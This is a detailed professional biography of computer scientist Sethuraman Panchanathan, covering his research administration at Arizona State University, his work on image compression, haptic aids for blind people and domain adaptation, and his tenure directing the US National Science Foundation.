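# Sethuraman Panchanathan: a professional biography

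## Education, rise at Arizona State University and service on the National Science Board

Sethuraman "Panch" Panchanathan is an Indian-born computer scientist and university administrator. He directed the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the independent federal agency that funds research and education across science and engineering, from June 2020 until he resigned in April 2025. Before that he spent more than two decades at Arizona State University (ASU), a large public university in Tempe, where he founded a laboratory for technology that helps disabled people and later ran the university's whole research organization. He returned to ASU as a professor in May 2025.

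| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1989–1997 | Assistant, then associate professor, University of Ottawa |
| 1997 | Joins ASU's computer science faculty |
| 2001–2020 | Founding director, Center for Cognitive Ubiquitous Computing (CUbiC), ASU |
| 2002–2008 | Department chair, then founding director of the School of Computing and Informatics, ASU |
| 2009–2011 | Deputy vice president for research, ASU; chief research officer from 2010 |
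| 2011–2020 | Head of Knowledge Enterprise, ASU's research organization |
| 2014–2020 | Member, National Science Board |
| 2020–2025 | Director, NSF |
| 2025– | University Professor of Technology and Innovation, ASU |

### Madras, Ottawa and the move to Arizona

Panchanathan comes from Chennai, formerly Madras. He earned a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Madras in 1981. He received a second bachelor's, in electronics and communication, from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1984 and a master's in electrical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras in 1986. He worked as a data communication engineer in Madras before moving to Canada, where he completed a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Ottawa in 1989. These dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae*.

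Ottawa hired him as an assistant professor the same year and gave him tenure in 1994. He founded its Visual Computing and Communications Laboratory in 1990. From 1992 he also co-directed a multimedia laboratory, where he worked on early versions of the systems that hospitals use to store and send radiology images. In his last two years there he sat on the Canadian committee for international multimedia standards, including JPEG and MPEG, the common formats for compressed pictures and video.

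He moved to ASU in 1997. In a 2020 interview, *Panchanathan Takes Up Baton as NSF Director* (Ambrose, 2020), he said he moved partly because he had always seen America as a land of opportunity, talent and enterprise. He also wanted his work "to influence and be influenced by things that happen in the marketplace", and he thought no country managed public-private partnerships better than the United States. As a Canadian citizen, he could enter on a visa program that came with the North American Free Trade Agreement. By the time of the interview he was a new agency head speaking to the science-policy press and had good reason to explain the move this way, but his later conduct fits the commercial motive. He co-founded two companies that developed technology for physical rehabilitation, MotionEase in 2004 and RehabDev in 2014.

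### From department chair to head of research

Panchanathan became chair of the Department of Computer Science and Engineering in 2002, the same year Michael Crow became ASU's president. Crow wanted to turn a teaching-heavy state university into a major research institution, and he needed people who would build new units. Panchanathan founded the Department of Biomedical Informatics, which applies computing to medical data, in partnership with the Mayo Clinic, and recruited some of its first faculty from Harvard, Stanford and Yale. He also founded the School of Computing and Informatics, whose informatics program let students from other subjects study computing through minors and concentrations. According to his CV, he directed the department from 2005 and the school from 2006; ASU has given 2006 for both. When he left the school for the central administration, his colleague Rao Kambhampati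 joked at the farewell lunch that "part of being a winner is acting like one", and that this had worked under Panchanathan.

Panchanathan became the university's chief research officer in 2010, though some accounts give 2009. On February 4, 2009, ASU (2009) announced his appointment to a different job, the new post of deputy vice president for Research and Economic Affairs, under the vice president, Rick Shangraw. Crow later reorganized that office and renamed it Knowledge Enterprise Development. ASU then named Panchanathan chief research officer, still as Shangraw's deputy. His CV and Ambrose both date the title to 2010.

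Shangraw left in November 2011 to run the ASU Foundation, the university's fundraising arm. Panchanathan succeeded him as senior vice president, rose to executive vice president in 2016, and held the job until he left for Washington in June 2020.

### What Knowledge Enterprise did

Panchanathan said his staff looked for research funding opportunities, helped professors write grant proposals, reviewed the drafts, took over some of the paperwork and found outside partners. His office also supervised the large institutes that cut across departments. When he took over, according to ASU's *Panchanathan named senior vice president for Knowledge Enterprise Development*, these included the Biodesign Institute, which works on health, security and sustainability; the Global Institute of Sustainability; and the Flexible Display Center, which the US Army had set up at ASU in 2004. He handled research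 agreements with hospital groups such as Banner Health and the Mayo Clinic, and relations with Arizona's 22 tribal nations. He also belonged to the small group around Crow that decided the university's budget and strategy.

The office also had a commercial side. The best-documented example is SkySong, a campus in Scottsdale where companies work alongside ASU's research and startup programs. In *Former NSF director aims to help make science, tech more accessible*, an ASU article on his return, Panchanathan described SkySong and a second site, MacroTechnology Works, as local versions of what he later did nationally at the NSF. Both are labs where the university works with industry partners and startups.

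Panchanathan inherited a working model in SkySong. By the time Shangraw left, ASU counted 50 companies on the site, 19 more with virtual affiliations, and over 700 jobs. Panchanathan extended the model, and his CV lists similar innovation sites in Chandler, Mesa, Glendale and Phoenix. The CV also credits him with launching SkySong Innovations, the company that manages ASU's patents and other intellectual property.

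The university also put up new buildings. The largest of the later ones, Biodesign C, opened in 2018 with 191,000 square feet and room for 80 lead researchers and 400 support staff.

### How much research grew, and whose growth it was

When the Senate confirmed Panchanathan as NSF director, ASU (2020) wrote that its research enterprise had grown "nearly four times in size" under his leadership, to more than $640 million a year. According to the agency's official biography, NSF's *Dr. Sethuraman Panchanathan, Director, National Science Foundation*, ASU "increased research performance fivefold" under his leadership. Neither source gives a starting year, which the size of the increase depends on.

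The best evidence comes from the NSF's own Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) survey. Each year, the agency's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) asks universities how much they spent on research from all funding sources.

The claim that ASU's research spending grew fivefold uses 2002 as its base year. ASU spent $123.0 million that year, according to the NSF's older table, *R&D expenditures at universities and colleges, ranked by FY 2009 R&D expenditures*. It spent 5.0 times as much in fiscal 2018, $617.7 million, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. ASU confirmed this base year in its Knowledge Enterprise profile, where it wrote that spending had "more than quintupled to $618 million" since 2002. Panchanathan used the same base in 2018, when ASU (2018) quoted him on growth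 over "the past 16 years". In 2002, however, he had just become chair of one department.

"Nearly four times" implies a base of about $160 million, which ASU was spending in 2004 or 2005. 2004 is more likely, because Panchanathan's slides *Arizona State University* (2016) measure growth from that year. They put it at 162 percent over the next ten years, against 49 percent for all US universities. That percentage implies a 2004 base of roughly $163 million, and $640 million is 3.9 times as much. His CV describes annual spending as "quadrupling", which also fits a 2004 start. He took charge of the office in 2011, seven years after that start.

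ASU's fiscal year ends on June 30, so fiscal 2011 is the last full year before he took over and fiscal 2020 ended a week after he left. Between those years, ASU's research spending grew from $355.2 million to $673.4 million, a factor of 1.9, while spending across all institutions in the survey grew by a factor of 1.3. From fiscal 2009, when he became deputy, to fiscal 2020, ASU's spending grew by a factor of about 2.2.

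| Fiscal years | Head of ASU research | ASU spending | ASU growth per year | All institutions, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2009 | Shangraw and predecessors | $123.0M to $281.6M | 12.6% | 6.1% |
| 2011–2020 | Panchanathan | $355.2M to $673.4M | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 2020–2024 | Successors | $673.4M to $1,003.3M | 10.5% | 8.0% |

The yearly rates are compound growth rates based on the survey's figures, not adjusted for inflation. The table leaves out growth from 2009 to 2010 because the NSF redesigned its survey that year. The new version, which Britt (2012) described in *With Help from ARRA, Universities Report $61 Billion in FY 2010*, covers all fields, while the older ranking counted only science and engineering. The change matters more for ASU than for most universities. ASU reported at the time that its fiscal 2009 total, including the humanities, education and other such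 fields, was $307 million, about 9 percent above the NSF's figure. If the same share was missing in 2002, the rise from 2002 to 2018 was about 4.6-fold rather than fivefold.

ASU's research spending nearly doubled in the nine years Panchanathan ran research, which is a good result. He had promised this as senior vice president, telling ASU that the goal was "doubling the research volume". Research spending at the University of Arizona grew by 25 percent over the same period. That university had spent more than three times as much on research as ASU in 2002, but by 2024 the two were almost level.

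It is harder to say how much of this growth was Panchanathan's doing, because ASU has credited overlapping periods of it to three men. When Shangraw left, the university wrote that he had "built" the portfolio to nearly $350 million, and noted a rise of almost 180 percent since 2002. ASU (2024) reported a more than sevenfold increase since Crow became president, and ASU (2025) reported an eightfold increase, to just over $1 billion. The fivefold increase credited to Panchanathan is also measured from Crow's arrival, but ends in 2018.

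Crow has the strongest claim to credit for the whole rise. He was president throughout and appointed both Shangraw and Panchanathan to their jobs. The Biodesign Institute and the Global Institute of Sustainability also both date from 2004, when Panchanathan was still running a department. In 2009, Panchanathan modestly attributed the rise to the efforts of the faculty, the hiring of top researchers and investment in new initiatives, partly with money from a state sales tax.

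By yearly rates, too, ASU was outgrowing other universities by more before he took over than it did under him, and it has continued to outgrow them since he left, though by less. He can fairly claim nine years of growth at more than twice the national rate, in an organization that was already growing quickly. That is a real achievement for a research office, even without counting the years before 2011, because momentum is easy to lose.

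Panchanathan's CV accurately describes ASU as "among the fastest growing" research universities. The NSF biography goes further, saying that ASU earned recognition as the "fastest growing" in the country. ASU made a similar claim in 2011, but it covered only the previous five years, before Panchanathan was in charge, and only universities spending more than $100 million. During his nine years in charge, New York University's spending grew 2.2 times and George Mason University's, from a much smaller base, grew 2.5 times.

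Federally funded work in science and engineering accounted for roughly a quarter of the increase in ASU's research spending. Spending on this work rose 47 percent, from $178.2 million in fiscal 2011 to $262.4 million in fiscal 2020, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures in science and engineering fields*. Total research spending grew about twice as fast. The rest of the increase came from other sources, such as the state, business, donors and the university itself, or went to fields outside science and engineering. ASU ranked 54th in the country on the federal measure in 2020. It ranked 43rd on total research spending, according to the Arizona Board of Regents' *2024 Annual Research Report* (2024).

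### The National Science Foundation and its board

The NSF's main job is to fund research, mostly at universities. It covers every field of fundamental science and engineering, as well as science education. According to Panchanathan, it makes about 12,000 competitive awards in an average year and supports about 2,000 colleges, universities and other institutions. It also pays for things no single university could afford, such as large telescopes in Chile and Hawaii, research ships and the US Antarctic Program. When Panchanathan became director, the NSF had a budget of $8.3 billion and funded nearly a quarter of all federally supported university research.

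Researchers compete for this money by submitting proposals. Outside experts in the field judge them, and NSF staff then decide which to fund, a process the agency calls merit review. The director oversees this system, the staff, the budget and the creation of new programs, so he or she influences research mainly by deciding what kinds of work the agency will invite proposals for. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the choice, for a six-year term, which is longer than a presidential term. Panchanathan, whom Donald Trump nominated, served under Trump, then Joe Biden, then Trump again.

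The National Science Board ranks above the NSF's director. It sets policy for the agency, oversees its work and advises the president and Congress on science more widely. The president appoints the board's members, and the director is also a member.

Barack Obama chose Panchanathan for the board in 2014, and he served until the spring of 2020. He chaired its Committee on Strategy from 2016 to 2018. For the next two years he sat on the committees for external engagement and for national science and engineering policy, and in 2019 he chaired the planning of the board's retreat. In its 2020 announcement, ASU credited him with helping to formulate the NSF's strategic plan but did not separate his contribution from that of other board members or the agency's staff. France Córdova, who directed the NSF for nearly all of his time on the board, called him a "bold, energizing presence" there.

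He kept his ASU job throughout and took on other advisory posts that brought him into contact with the same people. From 2016 to 2018 he chaired the Council on Research of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities. In 2018 Arizona's governor made him senior adviser for science and technology. In 2019 he testified to a Senate subcommittee on how the United States could stay competitive in research, and called for closer partnerships between government, industry and universities to bring new technology to market faster. By the time he took over the NSF in June 2020, Congress was debating a bill to give the agency a new directorate, or main division, for that kind of work.

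## Research on image compression, touch and machine learning

Panchanathan started out in image compression. His doctoral thesis at Ottawa, *Algorithms and architectures for image coding using vector quantization* (1989), dealt with vector quantization. In this method, an encoder cuts an image into small blocks of pixels, compares each block with a codebook (a numbered list of representative blocks), and stores the number of the closest entry instead of the block. To display the image, a decoder looks up each number in its own copy of the codebook and puts that entry in place.

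A block of 4 by 4 pixels, with 8 bits for each pixel, takes up 128 bits. Numbering the entries in a codebook of 256 takes only 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256, so the encoder replaces 128 bits with 8, a ratio of 16 to 1. In general, blocks of *a* by *b* pixels and a codebook of *n* entries require log₂(*n*)/(*ab*) bits per pixel, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Vector Quantization* (2004). With 1,024 entries, a 4 by 4 block needs 10 bits, and the ratio falls to 12.8 to 1. Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels with 256 entries would give 64 to 1, but each entry would represent 64 pixels and the picture would look coarser.

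The picture always loses some detail because the closest entry is seldom an exact match. A bigger codebook gives better matches but takes more storage. In *Vector Quantization*, Youssef gives typical sizes of 128 to 2,048 entries. Engineers build the codebook from sample images. The usual algorithm starts with a rough set of entries, assigns every sample block to its nearest entry and replaces each entry with the average of its blocks. It repeats the last two steps until the total error stops falling by much.

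Finding the closest entry is the slow part. A 512 by 512 image cut into 2 by 2 blocks has 65,536 of them, and checking each against 1,024 entries takes about 67 million comparisons. Panchanathan worked on hardware for this problem. *A Content-Addressable Memory Architecture For Image Coding Using Vector Quantization* (1991) describes a design based on memory that compares a query with all its contents simultaneously. While earlier parallel designs compared one image block with many codebook entries, his compared one entry with all the image's blocks, which saves more time because an image has more blocks than the codebook has entries. According to the paper, such a machine could even build a new codebook in under 33 milliseconds, about the length of one video frame.

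Vector quantization never became the everyday way to store pictures. JPEG and MPEG, the formats that did, use a different mathematical method.

### Searching compressed images

A computer can also use the codebook numbers to judge how alike two pictures are without rebuilding either one. Two photographs of the sea, for example, will share many codebook entries. *Image indexing using vector quantization* (Idris and Panchanathan, 1995) proposed two ways of making this comparison, and *Image and video indexing using vector quantization* (Idris and Panchanathan, 1997) tested them on compressed images and extended the idea to video.

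One way is to store a histogram with each codebook entry, counting how often each pixel value occurs in it. The sum of the histograms of all the entries an image uses closely approximates the histogram of the whole image and serves as the image's index. The other, simpler way is to count how often each codebook number occurs in the image and compare those counts.

The methods retrieved the right images 95 percent of the time at a compression ratio of 16 to 1, and 94 percent at 64 to 1. In video, the codebook numbers change abruptly when one shot cuts to the next, so they can also be used to find cuts. This worked for 97 percent of cuts at 16 to 1 and 90 percent at 64 to 1. An Ottawa thesis with the same title, *Image and video indexing using vector quantization*, went on to work out camera movements from how the numbers shifted between frames.

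These methods match patterns of pixels and do not recognize objects. Shuffling the blocks of a portrait would leave the counts the same. The methods suited the 1990s, when decompressing a large collection to search it took a lot of computing time.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional body in the field, made Panchanathan a fellow in 2001 for his "contributions to compressed domain processing and indexing in visual computing and communications", according to the IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 2001*.

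### CUbiC and its devices for blind people

In the same year he founded the Center for Cognitive Ubiquitous Computing (CUbiC) at ASU, and his research turned toward disability. In a 2021 interview with *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Talent and ideas are democratized in the sense that they are everywhere," he said he had wanted to know how technology could act as a companion that brings out the talent of people with a range of abilities. He also said that the best designs at CUbiC came from people who had a disability, because they understood the problem. His example was a note-taking device that a visually impaired student designed and that also helped sighted students.

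iCARE, a project for people who are blind or visually impaired, was CUbiC's flagship, according to the U.S. Economic Development Administration's *Sethuraman Panchanathan*. The center's most distinctive work was on conversation. Panchanathan told PBS that designers of assistive technology had concentrated on helping people navigate and read, and that "there hasn't been as much focus on social interactions". A blind person in a meeting cannot see whom a speaker is looking at, so they may answer a question meant for someone else. In CUbiC's focus groups, participants named large meetings as the hardest social setting.

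In response, the laboratory developed the Social Interaction Assistant, a set of wearable sensors and haptic devices, which convey information through touch. Krishna and Panchanathan (2010), in *Assistive Technologies as Effective Mediators in Interpersonal Social Interactions*, described how it could tell wearers about other people's facial expressions and alert them to their own habits, such as body rocking, that may put others off. The designers chose vibration over speech because spoken descriptions would interfere with conversation.

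One of the devices was a belt with small vibrating motors, which worked with a camera hidden in a pair of sunglasses. Software looked for faces in the camera's pictures. If someone stood to the wearer's right, the motors on the right side buzzed. The buzzing felt like a heartbeat, and its tempo indicated whether the person stood at an intimate, personal, social or public distance.

The VibroGlove put motors on the back of the fingers and hand, which left the palm free for handshakes. It drew facial expressions on the skin, using a U for a smile, an upside-down U for a frown, a circle for surprise, and more complicated patterns for anger, fear and disgust. McDaniel, Bala and colleagues (2014) report in *Affective Haptics for Enhancing Access to Social Interactions* that people learned to tell the patterns apart with little training. However, blind users asked for a device that also let them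 feel how the other person's face was moving, so that they would not have to rely on a label such as "happy".

That request led to the Haptic Chair, an office chair with a grid of motors in its mesh back. In the chair's first experiment, the team played 54 vibration patterns to 20 sighted graduate students and asked which emotion, if any, each one aroused. Agreement was weak. The students linked a pattern that snaked across the back to happiness in 28 percent of responses, and a burst from six motors to anger in 26 percent. Random guessing among the eight possible answers would give about 12 percent. Vibrations evidently carry little emotional meaning of their own, and in the team's later experiments users had to learn what the patterns meant.

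### What the Haptic Chair experiments found

*Recognition of Tactile Facial Action Units by Individuals Who Are Blind* (McDaniel, Tran and colleagues, 2019) reports the fullest test of the chair. The chair had 48 motors in six rows of eight. The motors produced patterns that stood for facial action units, the small movements, such as raising the eyebrows or dropping the jaw, that psychologists use to describe any expression. The chair was meant to convey these movements and let users judge for themselves what the other person felt.

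In one experiment, participants learned 15 of these movements, each at three speeds. An experimenter named each pattern, then played all 45 versions in random order and corrected wrong guesses. Anyone who scored 80 percent within four attempts went on to the test, which played every version three times, without corrections or repeats. Ten blind or visually impaired people recognized 78.3 percent of the patterns, and five sighted people recognized 78.9 percent. Random guessing would give about 7 percent. Participants found the smile and the dropped jaw easy and the raised inner eyebrows hard.

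A further experiment used 12 of the movements, alone or in pairs, to represent six emotions. Six blind or visually impaired people and five sighted people named both the movements and the emotion, and could ask for repeats. Together, the two groups recognized the emotion 87 percent of the time. *Tactile Facial Expressions and Associated Emotions toward Accessible Social Interactions* (McDaniel, Tran and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports a score of 86.2 percent for the blind and visually impaired group, so the sighted group must have scored about 88 percent.

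| | Movements: blind or visually impaired | Movements: sighted | Emotions: blind or visually impaired | Emotions: sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 14 | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Lost to equipment faults | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Did not pass training | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Counted in the result | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Average age of those counted | 42 | 23 | 42.5 | 22 |
| Recognized correctly | 78.3% | 78.9% | 86.2% | about 88% |

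These scores leave out everyone who failed the training, so they measure how well the chair works for people who can learn it quickly. In the movement experiment, half of the sighted people with usable data failed to qualify, compared with four of the 14 blind or visually impaired people, so the results compare the better half of the sighted group with most of the other group. Five of the six blind or visually impaired people in the emotion experiment had also taken part in the team's earlier studies with similar equipment.

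McDaniel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between blind and sighted people, but with groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected. They called the results "preliminary and inconclusive" for that reason and also pointed to the age gap. The pattern for raised cheeks malfunctioned in the emotion experiment, so the team discarded every answer that involved it, which left happiness and sadness with one pattern each. Fear was the hardest emotion to convey, and blind and visually impaired participants mistook it for surprise eight times.

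Most of the blind and visually impaired participants learned a dozen or more touch patterns in a short session and remembered them well enough to score far above chance. The experiments did not test whether the patterns help in a conversation. An operator sent them from a laptop, without a camera or a conversation partner.

The team had demonstrated the whole system in about 2016, as PBS's *Augmenting Social Cues for the Disabled* described. A webcam read the face of Troy McDaniel, CUbiC's associate director, and the chair passed his expressions to Bryan Duarte, a software engineering student who had lost his sight at 18. Duarte could tell when McDaniel smiled, but the software did not work on people wearing glasses and could not identify sadness or fear. In 2019 McDaniel and colleagues wrote that reading facial movements from video was largely solved, and they left that half of the device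 to existing software.

### Office-Home and learning without labels

A vision system that learns from one kind of picture often fails on another. Software trained on tidy product photographs may not recognize the same kettle in a dim kitchen. Labeling new pictures by hand is expensive, so researchers working on domain adaptation try to train a model on labeled pictures of one kind and make it work on unlabeled pictures of another. Panchanathan had been publishing on the problem since at least 2011. His laboratory's best-known contribution is *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017), which introduced both a dataset and a method.

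The dataset, Office-Home, has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories. The images come in four styles: art, clip art, product photographs from Amazon and ordinary photographs. A researcher trains a model on labeled images in one style and tests it on another, which makes twelve possible tasks. The previous standard dataset, Office, had about 4,100 images in 31 categories, too few to test the deep neural networks that had come to dominate the field.

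The method gives each image a short code, or hash, of 64 numbers that are each either −1 or +1. Images of the same kind of object should end up with similar codes, whatever their style. As in Panchanathan's work of the 1990s, a computer can then search a collection by comparing short codes. To learn the codes, the network adjusts itself to make the following quantity, its training loss, as small as possible:

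*J* = *L* + *γM* + *ηH*

*L* concerns the labeled images. Write *uᵢ* for the network's output for image *i*, and let *sᵢⱼ* be 1 if images *i* and *j* show the same kind of object and 0 if they do not. Then

*L* = Σ [log(1 + exp(*uᵢ*·*uⱼ*)) − *sᵢⱼ*(*uᵢ*·*uⱼ*)] + Σ ‖*uᵢ* − sgn(*uᵢ*)‖²

The first sum is small when matching objects have similar outputs and non-matching objects have different outputs. The second pulls every number in the output toward −1 or +1, because the final code keeps only each number's sign.

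*M* brings the two styles together. It measures how far apart the average labeled image and the average unlabeled image are, as the network represents them in each of its last three layers:

*M* = Σ ‖E[*φ*(labeled)] − E[*φ*(unlabeled)]‖²

Here E is the average, the sum is over the three layers, and *φ* is a transformation that makes the comparison sensitive to more than simple averages.

*H* concerns the unlabeled images. The network estimates the probability *pᵢⱼ* that unlabeled image *i* belongs to category *j* by comparing its output with those of labeled images in that category. For *n* unlabeled images,

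*H* = −(1/*n*) Σ *pᵢⱼ* log *pᵢⱼ*

This is the entropy of the guesses, which is lowest when the network settles on a single category for each image. It favors confident guesses, even if they are wrong. The constants *γ* and *η* set the weights of *M* and *H*.

On Office-Home the method classified 45.54 percent of images correctly, averaged over the twelve tasks. The best rival, the Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN), averaged 44.94 percent. DANN trains a network to produce features that do not reveal which style an image came from. It scored higher than the new method on five of the twelve tasks, including all three that started from art, so the results do not support the claim by Venkateswara and colleagues that their method "consistently outperforms" the others on Office-Home. DANN also scored higher on the older Office dataset, by 75.15 percent to 73.04, and they suggested that it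 does better when there are fewer categories. Without the entropy term, their method's average on Office-Home fell to 42.69 percent, below DANN's.

The method had a clearer lead in searching by code, where it averaged 0.480 across six sets of images on a standard 0-to-1 measure of search quality. The best method that used no labels at all averaged 0.382, while a system trained on labels for the right style of image reached 0.707.

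The low accuracy on Office-Home was due in good part to the underlying network, which was small by later standards. Even when the team trained a simple classifier on the network's features, using labeled images in the same style as the test images, it correctly classified only 45 percent of the art and 66 percent of the product photographs. Image models have improved greatly since 2017, so these scores are now of historical interest.

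The dataset stayed in use longer than the method. Researchers adopted its twelve tasks as a common test for new domain adaptation techniques, which made the paper Panchanathan's most cited. An undated, rough count in Academic Influence's *Sethuraman Panchanathan* lists 1,172 citations for the paper and 319 for his next most cited work, a 1997 review of image and video indexing.

### Authorship, funding and the market

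Panchanathan was usually listed last on his papers, after students and colleagues, as is customary for the head of a laboratory. The dblp bibliography lists 76 journal items and 195 conference papers by him through 2019, a total that would be hard to reach without a large group. According to the 2019 Haptic Chair paper, McDaniel conceived and designed the study, analyzed the results and wrote the paper, while Diep Tran carried out the experiments. Panchanathan raised the money, administered the project and supervised.

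He also chose the laboratory's direction and gave people room to work. In *Mediated Social Interpersonal Communication*, the dissertation behind much of the Social Interaction Assistant, Krishna (2011) thanked Panchanathan for his patience with a line of research usually closed to electrical engineering students. Krishna credited another colleague, Terri Hedgpeth, with guiding all his designs. It is fair to call Panchanathan the founder and leader of this research, but not the inventor of each device.

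None of the three devices appears to have reached the market. PBS described the Haptic Chair as a proof of concept, far from being sold, and three years later the team was still running pilot tests. Duarte was working on a wearable version. The team published the chair's software and shared its circuit designs as a kit for other researchers to build on. Panchanathan's two companies, MotionEase and RehabDev, worked on physical rehabilitation instead.

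Much of the money for this research came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which he later ran. The 2014 chair paper and the Office-Home paper both acknowledge NSF grant 1116360. The chair paper also lists grant 1069125, and grant 1828010 paid for the 2019 study. He was on the National Science Board when the last two papers came out, but NSF staff, not board members, choose which research proposals to fund.

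## Directing the National Science Foundation, 2020 to 2024

Donald Trump nominated Panchanathan on December 19, 2019. The Senate confirmed him by unanimous consent on June 18, 2020, according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *Senate Confirms Sethuraman Panchanathan as Next NSF Director* (2020). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the confirmation as a voice vote. Either way, the Senate recorded no individual votes. Panchanathan started work on June 23. Kelvin Droegemeier, the White House science adviser, had run the agency since France Córdova's term ended in March. He swore Panchanathan in on July 2.

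### His three priorities

Panchanathan told Ambrose that July that he wanted to bring more Americans across regions and income groups into science, keep the United States in the lead globally, and advance the frontiers of research. Almost any NSF director could have named the same goals, but he put the most personal energy into bringing more Americans into science.

The National Science Board coined the phrase "missing millions" for the people whom American science fails to recruit, and Panchanathan adopted it. NSF (2023) listed "Inspiring Missing Millions" among the director's three pillars in its budget request for 2024. In a 2021 profile in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, he asked how the country could "double or triple African American technology talent" and quadruple Native American talent. In August 2021 the agency put another $50 million into INCLUDES, which began in 2016, before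 he became director, and funds alliances of organizations that try to widen participation in science.

He also chose his campus visits with this in mind. Whole Community News' *NSF Director 'Panch' praises UO research programs, partnerships with community colleges* transcribes a 2024 speech at the University of Oregon in which he said he had not been to Stanford, Harvard, MIT or Berkeley, because they would do amazing work whether or not the director came. Small colleges, he said, need grants to pay for an office that finds grants and helps professors write proposals, but they win none without such an office. His GRANTED program aims to break that cycle by helping these colleges turn ideas into funded projects. He knew such offices well because his own organization at ASU had been one.

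On global leadership, he told Issues in Science and Technology that the country should insist on rules about intellectual property but should not take "a defensive posture in fundamental research". He was more guarded about decisions made above him. When Ambrose asked about Trump's suspension of H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, Panchanathan, an immigrant himself, said a new agency head should probably not take a position.

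### Is research a pipeline?

Panchanathan rejected the idea of research as a "linear pipeline", in which basic science comes first and technology follows. He told Ambrose that working on an application quite often changes researchers' basic questions and raises new ones. By 2021 he was comparing the NSF to DNA, with curiosity-driven research and research aimed at a use as two strands that inspire each other. For example, when engineers at his own laboratory, CUbiC, wanted a chair to convey facial expressions to blind people, they had to find out whether vibrations carry any emotional meaning, which is a basic question about perception.

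If Panchanathan is right, an agency that funds only basic research misses some good basic questions. His argument does not settle how much of the agency's money should go to applications, and Congress was considering a very large sum. Three weeks before his confirmation, the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, the Republican senator Todd Young and two House members had introduced the Endless Frontier Act. It would have renamed the agency the National Science and Technology Foundation and added a technology directorate for up to ten fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum computing and biotechnology. *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (Ambrose, 2020) reports that the directorate's recommended budget was $100 billion over five years, rising from $2 billion a year to $35 billion. The whole NSF had $8.3 billion at the time.

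Arden Bement, who directed the NSF from 2004 to 2010, called the directorate a "mistake". He thought money for applied technology should go through agencies whose specific missions need it. He also feared that Congress would come to see the favored technologies as more important than curiosity-driven research (Gwynne, 2020, *Bipartisan bill aims to revamp National Science Foundation*). Córdova disagreed, arguing that basic and applied work had grown together since the agency's founding.

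Panchanathan and Córdova were describing how research works, while Bement was predicting how Congress would behave, so their arguments only partly addressed each other. The sponsors had tried to address concerns like his with a clause that barred the new directorate from receiving money in any year when the rest of the agency's budget fell after inflation. Bement later joined other former directors and board chairs in a letter supporting "the spirit of this legislation", according to the American Ceramic Society.

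Panchanathan declined to comment on the bill in 2020. A year later he still would not discuss pending legislation, but he effectively endorsed the bill by saying that its concept was "no different" from what he had been saying himself.

### The new directorate

The bill shrank as it moved through Congress. Ambrose (2021) reported that leaders of key Senate committees wanted significant changes and that some senators questioned whether to transform the NSF at all. An amendment by Senator Ben Ray Luján then moved most of the money to the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, thought the NSF's own advocacy had also influenced the changes, given worries that the technology directorate would have too much autonomy and pull the agency away from basic science. By 2022 the Senate wanted the directorate's budget to reach $9.3 billion a year within five years, while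 the House wanted $3.4 billion.

On March 16, 2022, Panchanathan announced the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. A spending law that Joe Biden had signed the day before allowed the agency to set up a directorate. TIP was the NSF's first new directorate in more than 30 years. Panchanathan put Erwin Gianchandani, a senior official from the computing directorate, in charge.

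The Computing Research Association's *NSF Announces the Establishment of New TIP Directorate* (2022) described the Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships (TIP) as "at present" "just a reorganization of existing programs," though the association expected new programs to follow. The programs being moved into TIP were grants to small businesses, the Innovation Corps, which trains researchers as entrepreneurs, and two other programs for getting research into use (NSF, 2022). The agency had asked for $865 million for TIP, a little under half of it from existing programs. *NSF Stands Up Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships* (Ambrose, 2022) explained that this plan assumed a 20 percent increase in the NSF's budget. Congress approved a 4 percent increase and barred the agency from cutting core research to make up the difference.

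Panchanathan launched TIP, and ASU has written that he also "envisioned" it, but Schumer had suggested a version of a technology directorate first, in 2019. Panchanathan and his staff designed TIP as a modest body that works across all the research directorates, whereas Schumer's bill had proposed one several times the size of the rest of the agency. The leaders of the House Science Committee praised the result.

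### What Congress promised and what it paid

In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave TIP a basis in law and authorized spending levels for the NSF through 2027. The agency can spend only what Congress appropriates each year.

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ millions) | Regular appropriation | One-time additions | Total provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No level set | 8,278 | 76 | 8,354 |
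| 2021 | No level set | 8,487 | 600 | 9,087 |
| 2022 | No level set | 8,838 | 25 | 8,863 |
| 2023 | 11,897 | 8,839 | 1,038 | 9,877 |
| 2024 | 15,647 | 9,060 | None | 9,060 |

NSF's *FY 2025 Budget Request to Congress* gives the appropriations through 2023, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) gives the authorizations and the 2024 figure. The one-time additions were mostly for the pandemic and disaster relief. Congress had settled the 2020 budget before Panchanathan arrived.

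In 2023 the NSF received $2 billion (17 percent) less than its authorized level, the largest gap among the three research agencies compared in the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. In 2024 the gap grew to $6.6 billion (42 percent). NSF's *Fiscal Year 2024 Appropriations* describes the 2024 funding as a 5 percent cut because the agency counted about $700 million of the 2023 additions as part of its base. The 2024 funding was slightly higher than the regular 2023 appropriation alone.

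Inflation more than offset the increases in the NSF's regular budget. Based on Congressional Research Service figures, the budget peaked in constant dollars in 2020 and was about 7 percent lower by 2024. A director can argue for money, but Congress decides the amount. It gave the NSF more than Trump had requested for 2020 and 2021 and less than Biden requested for each of the next three years.

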